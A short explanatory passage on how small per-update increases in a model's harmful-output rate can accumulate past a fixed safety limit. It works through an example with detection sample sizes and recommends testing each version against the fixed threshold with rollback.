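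Small losses can add up unnoticed if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose that every update raises the model's harmful rate by 0.3 percentage points, starting from 2.1%. The fourth update brings the rate to 3.3%, which is over the company's 3% limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting any one of these increases, the company would need about 38,000 fresh prompts for each version. It should therefore test each update against the fixed 3% limit and keep the last version that passed, to restore if the new one fails.
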